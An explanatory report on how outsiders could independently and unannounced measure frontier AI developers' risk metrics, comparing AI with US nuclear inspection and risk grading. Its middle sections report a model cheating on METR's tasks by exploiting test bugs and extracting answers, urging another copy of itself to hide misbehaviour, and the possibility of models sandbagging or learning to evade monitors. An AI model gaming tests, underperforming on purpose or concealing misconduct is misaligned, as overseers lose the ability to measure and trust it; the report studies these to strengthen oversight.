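# Independent and unannounced measurement of AI developers' risk metrics by outside parties

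## What is an AI risk metric, and what would it mean for outsiders to measure it?

A risk metric is a number used to judge how dangerous a technology is. AI risk metrics include measures of a model, such as the length of task it can finish without help, and measures of a company's practices, such as the share of misbehaviour its monitoring catches. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") systems produce most of these numbers themselves. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. Internal teams first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they test whether the company's safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

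Governments increasingly expect risk assessments, but the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 leave the method largely open, and the EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Outsiders already check some of this work, but mostly on the developer's terms. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information (Brundage, Dreksler et al., *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Under a more demanding proposal, outside measurers (people or bodies that are not part of the developer) would produce the figures with their own methods, from inside the company and sometimes without notice.

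### Why regulators of rare disasters use surrogates

Much of the concern about advanced AI centres on loss of control, which the EU's code of practice defines roughly as people no longer being able to reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares this definition with a stricter one from the International AI Safety Report, under which a system must operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A system that cheats to get a high score on a test arguably meets the code's definition, because it has escaped reliable direction, but it doesn't meet the stricter one, because its users can easily regain control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly still, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose some control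 to systems far below superhuman ability.

Even with an agreed definition, counting past disasters would not help much. Jackson and colleagues compare the problem with flood insurance, where modellers can check their predictions against flood records. The AI catastrophes that risk models address have not happened, so no such record exists, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. A clean record also proves little. If disasters strike at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of ten quiet years is e^(−10λ), which falls to 5 per cent at λ = 0.3. Ten years without a disaster therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every three years. The rate for AI is also unlikely to be constant, because the systems keep changing. A laboratory cannot stage the event either. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos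 and colleagues (2025) list loss of control among the risks that nobody can test directly, and add that it is very difficult to say which observable features of a system indicate it.

Nuclear regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, contrasts a reactor with a coal plant. A coal plant does its harm continuously, so a regulator can measure the emissions and order corrections. A single event at a reactor may exceed what society will accept, so the regulator has to judge the risk beforehand. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a goal that an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of that person's risk from all other accidents. It set a parallel goal for cancer deaths. White says that measuring either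 risk directly is close to infeasible in practice.

The NRC's staff therefore worked out surrogates, which are intermediate quantities that can be measured or calculated in place of a harm too rare or too severe to count directly. The best known is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel in the core. The US benchmark is below 1 in 10,000 per year. A hundred reactors at that benchmark would have one such accident per century on average. Core damage serves as a surrogate for public deaths because an accident that kills people off the site damages the core first, although the containment building may still hold the radioactive material in. Two further surrogates cover later steps. The containment should fail in fewer than one in ten core-damage accidents, and the frequency of a large radioactive release should stay below one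 in a million per year.

Analysts calculate core damage frequency by probabilistic risk assessment rather than by counting past meltdowns. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply this method on a large scale. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, and draw an event tree whose branches show whether each safety system works or fails. For each system, they then use a fault tree to work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would disable it. In a hypothetical example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence contributes 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The core damage frequency is the sum over all sequences that lead to core damage. Touzet and colleagues describe this as the first of three levels of nuclear assessment. The second covers containment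 failure and release, and the third covers the consequences for health and the environment outside the plant.

Such a figure depends heavily on its assumptions. White notes that the NRC's staff derived the benchmarks from a large reactor of 2,441 thermal megawatts, and that they may be far too strict for a 5-megawatt microreactor, which holds much less radioactive material. According to White, as of December 2024 the NRC had used such metrics to inform decisions but had never formally required them. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, goes further. It requires documented observations, measurements and tests for certification, and rejects probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them. That is a serious objection to relying heavily on any calculated risk figure, and it applies more strongly to AI than to reactors.

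### What could play that part for AI

Reactor analysts can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this does not carry over: a neural network does not divide into parts with failure rates of their own, and further training can change how it makes decisions. Their version of the method has assessors trace pathways from a system's capabilities to harm in society, then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often whole orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact values. For misuse the estimate takes the form

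P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse).

The conditions in that formula matter. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, although a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If two steps each succeed one time in ten, the chance that both succeed is 1 in 100 if they are independent, and nearly 1 in 10 if they almost always succeed or fail together.

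Such a model needs observable inputs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a baseline risk without AI and choose "key risk indicators", such as benchmark scores. They then ask experts how a given score would change each factor in the model, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. They use repeated random sampling to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the final estimate. This approach suits cyberattacks because there are past attacks to draw on. Loss of control has no such history, and Jackson and colleagues know of no shared catalogue of its steps like the one security analysts use for attacks.

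Four quantities are plausible surrogates for it all the same. The numbers in the examples are invented.

- **The length of tasks done without help.** A model that completes half of the programming jobs that take a skilled person four hours scores four hours.
- **The share of harmful actions that monitoring catches.** Testers have an AI agent attempt 200 acts of sabotage, and the developer's monitoring flags 180 of them, or 90 per cent.
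- **The rate of unauthorised actions.** In 100,000 working sessions, agents use a password that nobody gave them three times.
- **The share of AI research led by AI.** In 20 of 100 sampled research projects an AI system, and not a person, directs the work.

Task length and the research share give some indication of how much a system could do, and how fast its successors might improve, with little human involvement. The catch rate describes how well a barrier works, much as containment failure does for a reactor. Unauthorised actions are possible precursors, the kind of small event that might come before a large one. Existing proposals overlap with this list. Chin and colleagues cite seven indicators from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, including unauthorised acquisition of resources, and mention that Meta's safety policy gives autonomous AI research as an example of an enabling capability.

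An engineer can say roughly how damage to a reactor core leads to a radioactive release, and how a release leads to deaths. None of the four AI metrics has a comparable account linking it to harm. For example, we don't know how much a fall in the catch rate from 95 to 90 per cent adds to the probability of losing control. For now, the four metrics are therefore better at showing whether risk is rising or falling than how much risk there is.

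Risk metrics are also subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people are judged by it. A developer under pressure to raise its catch rate can plant cruder sabotage in the test. One under pressure to reduce unauthorised actions can grant wider permissions, so that the same behaviour no longer counts as unauthorised. Either change improves the number without making anything safer. The AI system under test may also distort the results. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised concerns about gaming and "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

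### Three degrees of outside involvement

"Third-party assessment" can mean very different amounts of work. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring catches 95 per cent of harmful actions.

The lightest form of outside involvement is to review the developer's reasoning. The reviewer reads the test design and asks whether the planted actions resemble the ones that matter, and whether 95 per cent supports the conclusion that the system is safe to use. The Frontier Model Forum divides this work into "methodology review", which examines the tests, and "holistic review", which follows the argument from results to safety claims. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what runs in practice, and that a reviewer who does not run the test cannot catch errors in its execution.

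A second degree is for the outsider to repeat the test with the same planted actions, monitoring and scoring. According to the Forum, replication often reveals coding mistakes, biased scoring or results that shift with small changes of wording. It may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts, which is often hard to arrange. Replication also repeats any flaws in the test's design, so if the planted sabotage was too easy to spot, a perfect replication would give 95 per cent again.

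In the third degree, the outsider uses its own method, writing the sabotage attempts and deciding what counts as caught. The Forum classifies this under "robustness", which includes attempts to break the safeguards as an attacker would. It gives two examples of outsiders with their own methods, METR, a non-profit that tests how far AI systems can act autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs of scheming. The drawbacks it lists are cost, uneven quality and a shortage of people with both testing skills and knowledge of the relevant danger.

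This report uses *confirmatory review* for both review and replication, which the Forum groups together as "confirmation". *Independent measurement* requires an outsider to produce a figure with its own method from evidence it obtained itself. This is narrower than the Forum's "robustness", because the Forum's open-ended assessments can involve a developer's own staff if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. An outsider who applies its own method to activity logs that the company selected does not meet the definition either, because the result covers only those logs. The Forum also describes "supplementation", in which outside experts build tests for the developer's internal use, which adds expertise but does not provide an outside check.

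### Independence, continuous presence and surprise

Proposals for outside measurement often run together three features that an arrangement can have separately.

Independence concerns the evaluator's motives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes evaluation by the developer (first party), by its contractors (second party) and by outsiders with no commercial or contractual ties to it (third party). Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that one organisation should not both sell services to a developer and audit it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk-management standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to ensure it is independent.

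Continuous presence addresses the problem of audit results going out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and periodic in-depth assessments of areas that change more slowly, such as governance.

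A developer has less chance to prepare for an unannounced measurement. The outside party can withhold the date, the model or team to be measured, or the tests to be used, so a developer that knows the date may still not know the tests.

Independence, continuous monitoring and surprise can each occur without the others. A resident inspector, a regulator's employee stationed full time at a site, is independent and always present, but not unannounced. A company's own security team can run an unannounced test on its colleagues but isn't independent. A financial auditor is independent but comes by appointment and then leaves. Brundage and colleagues list eight principles, including one on independence and one on continuous monitoring, but none on surprise. The California report gives one reason why surprise is difficult for AI. Third-party evaluators need both access to the model and the developer's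 permission, and an evaluator who has to ask permission for each test gives the developer notice of it.

### Who should do the calculation

In one approach, the developer calculates the risk metric. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which regulators require developers to model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with limits they set in advance when deciding whether to certify a system for deployment. They present this as one coherent option and say that the choice of who models and who audits is still open. The main argument for having developers model the risk is that internal teams understand their systems and how they built them far better than outsiders can. Some participants in the workshop also thought it fair for companies to bear the burden of producing at least a baseline model, which outsiders could then challenge or extend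 with their own information.

The other answer is that outsiders should compute the figure themselves. Brundage and colleagues partly support this. They want auditors to define metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked, though their auditors mainly verify claims and evaluate practices against standards. Jackson and colleagues discuss a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would draw together several independently developed risk models. They also report that governments have pressed the climate panel towards cautious conclusions, and that AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to put the same pressure on an AI panel.

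The disagreement is largely about what an audit can achieve when there are no past events to check a model against. Auditors of a loss-of-control estimate can find faulty logic or missing scenarios, but they have no outcomes to show that the number is wrong, as auditors of flood models do. A second estimate at least provides something to compare the first with. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise confidence, and that divergence shows which assumptions matter most. This favours calculation by outsiders, but only if their assumptions and evidence are separate from the developer's. If two teams use the same benchmark and the same company logs, they may agree because they share a mistake. Their numbers may also be hard to compare at all if they structure their models differently.

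The two answers are compatible, because US nuclear operators calculate core damage frequency for their plants and the regulator also maintains its own risk models. For AI, even the more modest arrangement is not yet standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 0 per cent for third-party validation of its risk models. In the framework, the developer promised to involve outside parties "where appropriate" but did not mention any role for them in the modelling.

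## How can a developer's own figure mislead without a false statement?

A developer that measures its own system decides which version to test, what tools to give it, what counts as a success, when to run the test and which results to publish. Each decision may be reasonable and still change the figure a lot. The developer can gain from a high score on a puzzle benchmark, which helps to sell the model, or from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, which makes the model easier to release. Some of the clearest examples come from ordinary capability benchmarks, but developers make the same choices when they measure risk.

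### Which version the developer submits

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model, and these ratings are very influential in the press and the industry. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish the rating of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

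Such a policy rewards luck as well as quality. Every rating contains some error, because the number of votes is finite, and the highest of several ratings tends to be one in which the error was favourable. If a company submits N versions whose ratings R₁ to R_N come from the same distribution, then

E[max(R₁, …, R_N)] > E[Rᵢ] for N ≥ 2,

as long as the ratings vary at all. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that the error in each rating is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average the best of the 27 will score about 20 points above its true level.

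Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the AI company where several of them work, without telling the site they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance alone can explain the gap, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

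Nobody outside Meta and the site saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so the study shows that Meta had an opportunity to gain, but not how much it gained. The paper's simulation figures are also inconsistent, as one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Cohere, whose researchers were criticising the leaderboard, also competes on it.

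With a risk metric, a developer would favor the lowest score instead of the highest, so one with several near-final versions could report the dangerous-capability score of the weakest. Having an outsider run the test does not by itself remove this problem. Chatbot Arena was an outsider and collected the votes itself, but companies controlled what they submitted and what they withdrew. Singh and colleagues recommend banning the retraction of scores and setting a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. An outsider with the power to see every version and publish every score would largely remove the problem, provided it could also confirm that the version it tested is the one in use.

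### How hard the tester draws out the model's abilities

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Its effect can be larger than the difference between two generations of models. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives models unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently they use their moves compared with human players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's attempt to find out why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly on the benchmark.

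The difference in scores came largely from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older moves instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products. With these changes, the same model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

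The choice of harness also made a large difference for the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, the best score was 99.9 per cent. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness, against 35.2 per cent with the first.

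OpenAI's launch page gave Astra's score as 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how that figure spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges that it had printed the comparison without that caveat. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so the rise was 55 percentage points rather than 92. Both of Astra's scores were correct, but comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerated the improvement.

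ARC Prize ran both tests, so using an outsider did not settle which figure was right. A common harness stops each developer from choosing conditions that make its own model look better, but it can also understate a model's abilities. In a test of dangerous abilities, understatement is the more hazardous error, because a real attacker or an unsupervised agent may have a better set-up. An outside measurer reduces the developer's freedom to choose conditions but may introduce a new error through lack of skill. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both harnesses. The same practice would suit risk metrics, with a standard set-up for comparing models and the strongest available one for judging danger.

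### What counts as a success

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model has a one-in-two chance of completing without help. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and reads the time horizon off the curve.

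The model often cheated, by which METR (2026) means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

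| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The long tasks determine where the curve falls to one half, and discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of them. Counting the cheating as success removes failures that would otherwise lower the curve, so the estimate is far longer than the longest task in the set.

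METR published all three figures and described none of them as robust. A developer could have published only the first, with a correct description of the method, and readers would have seen a model roughly level with an older competitor. The usual rule makes sense because a model that steals the answer has not done the work. Yet for someone worried about loss of control, a successful break-in to the scoring system is important evidence, and a single time-horizon figure does not show it. An outside measurer faces the same ambiguity because every scorer needs a rule, but it can have less stake in the result and so less reason to hide the alternative figures.

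### When the test takes place

A company may have its most advanced models for weeks or months before the public sees them, so a figure based on released models can be out of date the day it appears. Anthropic's estimates of how much faster its models are improving than in the past are an example. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) follows the estimates over about six weeks in autumn 2026. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and its document for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR examined internal data and estimated about 1.9.

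According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure of 1.9 was higher than the Haiku figure of 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the added data came from the newest models, which matter most for judging present risk.

Risk reports go out of date in the same way. In spring 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

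A company can also choose a convenient period to measure. Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research went to safety work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that figure covered only the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The week may well have been typical, but only the company could know. Outside parties that set their own dates remove this choice, and those that work inside the company can include unreleased models. Their results can still become outdated, and whether they could also keep the dates secret is a separate problem of access.

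### Which results reach the public

Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the report that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would have thought the speed-up was further below two than it was by that measure.

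The choice of unit has a similar effect. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002 per cent of them, or one in 47,000. That rate is tiny, but it amounts to more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month. Anthropic gave both the rate and the total, so readers could work this out. Neither number shows what share of harmful actions the monitor caught, because neither includes the ones it missed. A low figure could come from a weak monitor or from agents that rarely attempt harmful actions.

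An outside evaluator can reduce selective publication only as far as its contract allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say that Anthropic had made redactions. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol carried a similar warning that OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. In both cases the public got an outside judgement but not enough evidence to check it.

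### When the company's own models do the rating

Some risk metrics have no natural score, so somebody has to judge them. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Claude "led" 26 per cent of it in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

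The figure is sensitive to where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas was at AL5, so with 26 per cent at AL4, at least 64 per cent was at AL3. If a slightly more generous rater moved one in ten of those AL3 tasks up a level, the index would rise from 26 to about 32 per cent with no change in how anyone worked. A rater model may also systematically overstate or understate the role of AI. If the company replaced the rater with a newer model between two editions, the replacement could account for part of any trend. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

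Human self-assessment is no safer. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff, in informal Slack polls in October, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because a faster individual does not mean an equally faster company. A simple calculation illustrates the second point. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

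1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times.

METR (2026) had raised similar objections in its review of the February risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and criticised the staff survey behind that conclusion for its sample size, framing and coarse-grained questions.

An outside measurer can remove the conflict of interest by having its own people rate a sample of the work, but it still depends on the developer's records. If staff do not write down the instructions they gave an agent, or agents write the summaries of their own work, a human rater will be judging from the same incomplete account as the AI rater did. An outsider that relies on an AI rater keeps more of the original figure's weaknesses, especially if it rents that rater from the company under assessment.

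### When the model recognises the test

Besides the choices people make, a model's evaluation awareness can make a figure misleading, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in it. Cues can include artificial file names, an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a task that resembles a published benchmark.

Let r be the rate of harmful actions in ordinary use, a the share of tests that the model recognises, and s the rate of harmful actions in those recognised tests. The rate that the tester measures is

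m = (1 − a)r + as.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary sessions, but recognises three-quarters of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The measured rate is then 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the true rate. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error around 0.5 per cent but would not bring the estimate closer to 2 per cent.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, distorts measures of ability in the same way. If a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks but fails on purpose whenever it recognises the test, the same three-quarters recognition rate would reduce its score to 15 per cent. A developer could report that score in good faith and conclude that the model was below its danger threshold. Poor elicitation also lowers the score, and a tester who sees only the score cannot tell which was the cause.

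METR's recent work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this problem occurs in practice. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", but did not report how often this occurred. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This does not establish that the model deliberately did worse on METR's tasks, and the cheating that METR detected was aimed at a higher score.

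METR took some comfort from how visible the misconduct was, because it thought that if OpenAI's monitoring could find these incidents, it would probably also find more serious ones. METR partly credited this visibility to OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. But METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of unauthorised actions is therefore hard to interpret, because either better behaviour or better concealment could produce it.

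Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, affects an outside measurer's results almost as much as a developer's. The measurer can reduce the effect by using tests that the model has not met in training, reading its chain of thought, and comparing test results with records of real use. METR says that checking whether models have merely become better at evading monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide. Testing a company without warning does not solve the problem, because the model may still recognise the test even when the staff did not expect it.

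### The case for developers measuring themselves

The argument that internal teams understand their systems best applies to testing as well as to risk modelling. For example, OpenAI's engineers, who knew how they had trained the model, found a flaw in the ARC-AGI-3 test conditions by reading the game logs. OpenAI concludes that people comparing models should rely on tests with the settings it uses in its own products. It had a commercial interest in the higher score, but its technical point is sound and also applies to tests of dangerous abilities.

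Developers also have evidence that outsiders lack. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the speed of progress because most research happens inside the companies. He defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the danger. Even with good access, outsiders need time to understand what they see. Infobae reports that METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during an assessment of about eleven weeks, and that METR had no confidence in its final view.

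These reasons support involving developers more strongly than they support leaving the measurement to them. Anthropic's detailed knowledge did not prevent the problems that METR found in its February report. A company can also share access, as Anthropic did for the later assessment, and McCandlish himself argues that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture.

Even that assessment was not fully independent, because METR based its estimate of 1.9 on data that Anthropic supplied and on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR considered two explanations for the lower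 figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. An outsider could test the first explanation by running the benchmarks on the older models.

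## How do nuclear inspectors measure a plant's risk for themselves?

US nuclear inspectors used to depend on operators' records, much as METR depended on Anthropic's data. In the 1970s they worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. *Placing Resident Inspectors At Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, notes that inspectors had to put considerable trust in the owners' statements and documents. The NRC has since stationed its own staff permanently at every plant. It has also built its own mathematical models of the plants, so it can calculate a core damage frequency without asking the operator for one.

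### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974, and 20 inspectors started work at plants in 1978. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors. Each site now has at least two, who have an office there. In 2022 the NRC reported about 150 resident inspectors in total, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

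Residents spend the day watching the plant operate. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, observe tests and repairs, and walk through the buildings to look at the equipment. They ask employees about safety concerns and can receive allegations from them. They also read the plant's corrective action records, which list the problems the operator has found and what it did about them. Some inspections take place at night or at weekends. After an accident or a fault, the residents give the NRC its first assessment of what happened.

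Resident inspectors can go anywhere in the plant without an escort, so staff have little chance to prepare for them. Visits from regional inspectors are easier to anticipate. GAO found that managers could often predict the date of an inspection, and that getting through site security could take half an hour, which might be enough to forewarn them. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, now forbids plant staff to tell others on the site that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

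Resident inspectors may grow too close to the people they inspect. GAO warned in 1979 that a resident might start to feel part of the plant's organisation and defend it against outside criticism. The NRC therefore discourages residents from joining social activities with plant employees, requires them to disclose earlier relationships, and moves them on after at most seven years. The limit used to be five years. In 1997, when the NRC was preparing to try seven, its staff wrote that the five-year rule appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but they also wanted to retain experience. The staff based this view of the rule on judgement rather than measurement, and GAO had already complained that the NRC had no definitive way to measure how well its inspections worked.

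Some residents also told GAO that the NRC had assigned them so many routine checks, mostly of records, that they had too little time to investigate independently. One feared missing serious problems as a result. GAO recommended that residents concentrate on direct observation and leave most of the paperwork to regional inspectors. Keeping inspectors at a plant permanently is of limited use if they spend their days reading records they could have read in the regional office.

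### How the NRC grades what it finds

Since April 2000 the NRC has assessed plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced a rating system that critics considered inconsistent and highly subjective. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes seven areas, called cornerstones, that inspectors cover at every plant. Three are preventing the events that start accidents, keeping safety systems ready, and maintaining the physical barriers around the fuel. The other four are emergency planning, radiation doses to workers, radiation doses to the public, and security.

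The NRC combines two kinds of evidence in its assessments. Operators report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, how often important systems are unavailable, and how much reactor coolant leaks. Inspectors check samples of these reports. They also make their own findings, each identifying something the operator did wrong that is more than a minor lapse. Indicators and findings each get a colour, from Green through White and Yellow to Red.

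For most findings about reactor safety, the colour shows the estimated increase in core damage frequency caused by the operator's mistake. Findings about security or emergency planning are rated on other scales.

| Colour | Estimated increase in core damage frequency |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million per year |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million per year |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million per year |
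| Red | More than 100 in a million per year |

The US benchmark for a plant's total risk from all causes is 1 in 10,000 per year, and a single Red finding adds more than that.

NRC analysts estimate the increase with Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. These grew out of simplified event trees that the agency used in the early 1980s to analyse precursors (equipment faults and events that could have led to an accident). The models now combine event trees with the fault trees described earlier, and the NRC intends them to represent each plant as it was built and is run, as far as is practical. At one point, 77 models covered the 104 US reactors then in operation, according to the NRC's *Improving Safety Through Risk Assessment*, so some reactors shared a model.

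The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atomic Speedometers* compares an operator's risk model to the speedometer in a car. The regulator's model is then something like a police radar gun, except that a radar gun measures speed directly, while the regulator has to calculate the risk, as the operator does.

### One finding from discovery to colour

The following example uses invented numbers and a much simpler plant than any real one. The plant needs electricity to cool its reactor. If it loses its outside supply, either of two diesel generators can take over. The supply fails about once in 50 years, each generator fails to start one time in 20, and if both fail, staff are too late to restore power one time in ten. The core damage frequency from this sequence is normally

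0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million per year.

A resident inspector watching a routine test sees one generator fail to start. The maintenance log shows that a crew fitted the wrong fuel valve 30 days earlier. The inspector first determines that the operator fell short of a requirement or standard, and then that the lapse was more than minor, because the generator could not have done its job. The inspector then uses a set of screening questions to separate findings that are clearly Green from those that need a detailed calculation, and passes this one to a risk analyst.

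The analyst changes the chance that the faulty generator fails from one in 20 to certainty and runs the model again:

0.02 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 100 in a million per year.

The frequency was 95 in a million higher than normal during the 30 days the fault lasted. The analyst multiplies this difference by 30/365 to get an increase of about 8 in a million for the year, which makes the finding White. The operator must fix the cause, and the NRC will carry out extra inspections. If the finding had been Green, the operator would still have had to correct the problem, but the NRC would not have needed to inspect further.

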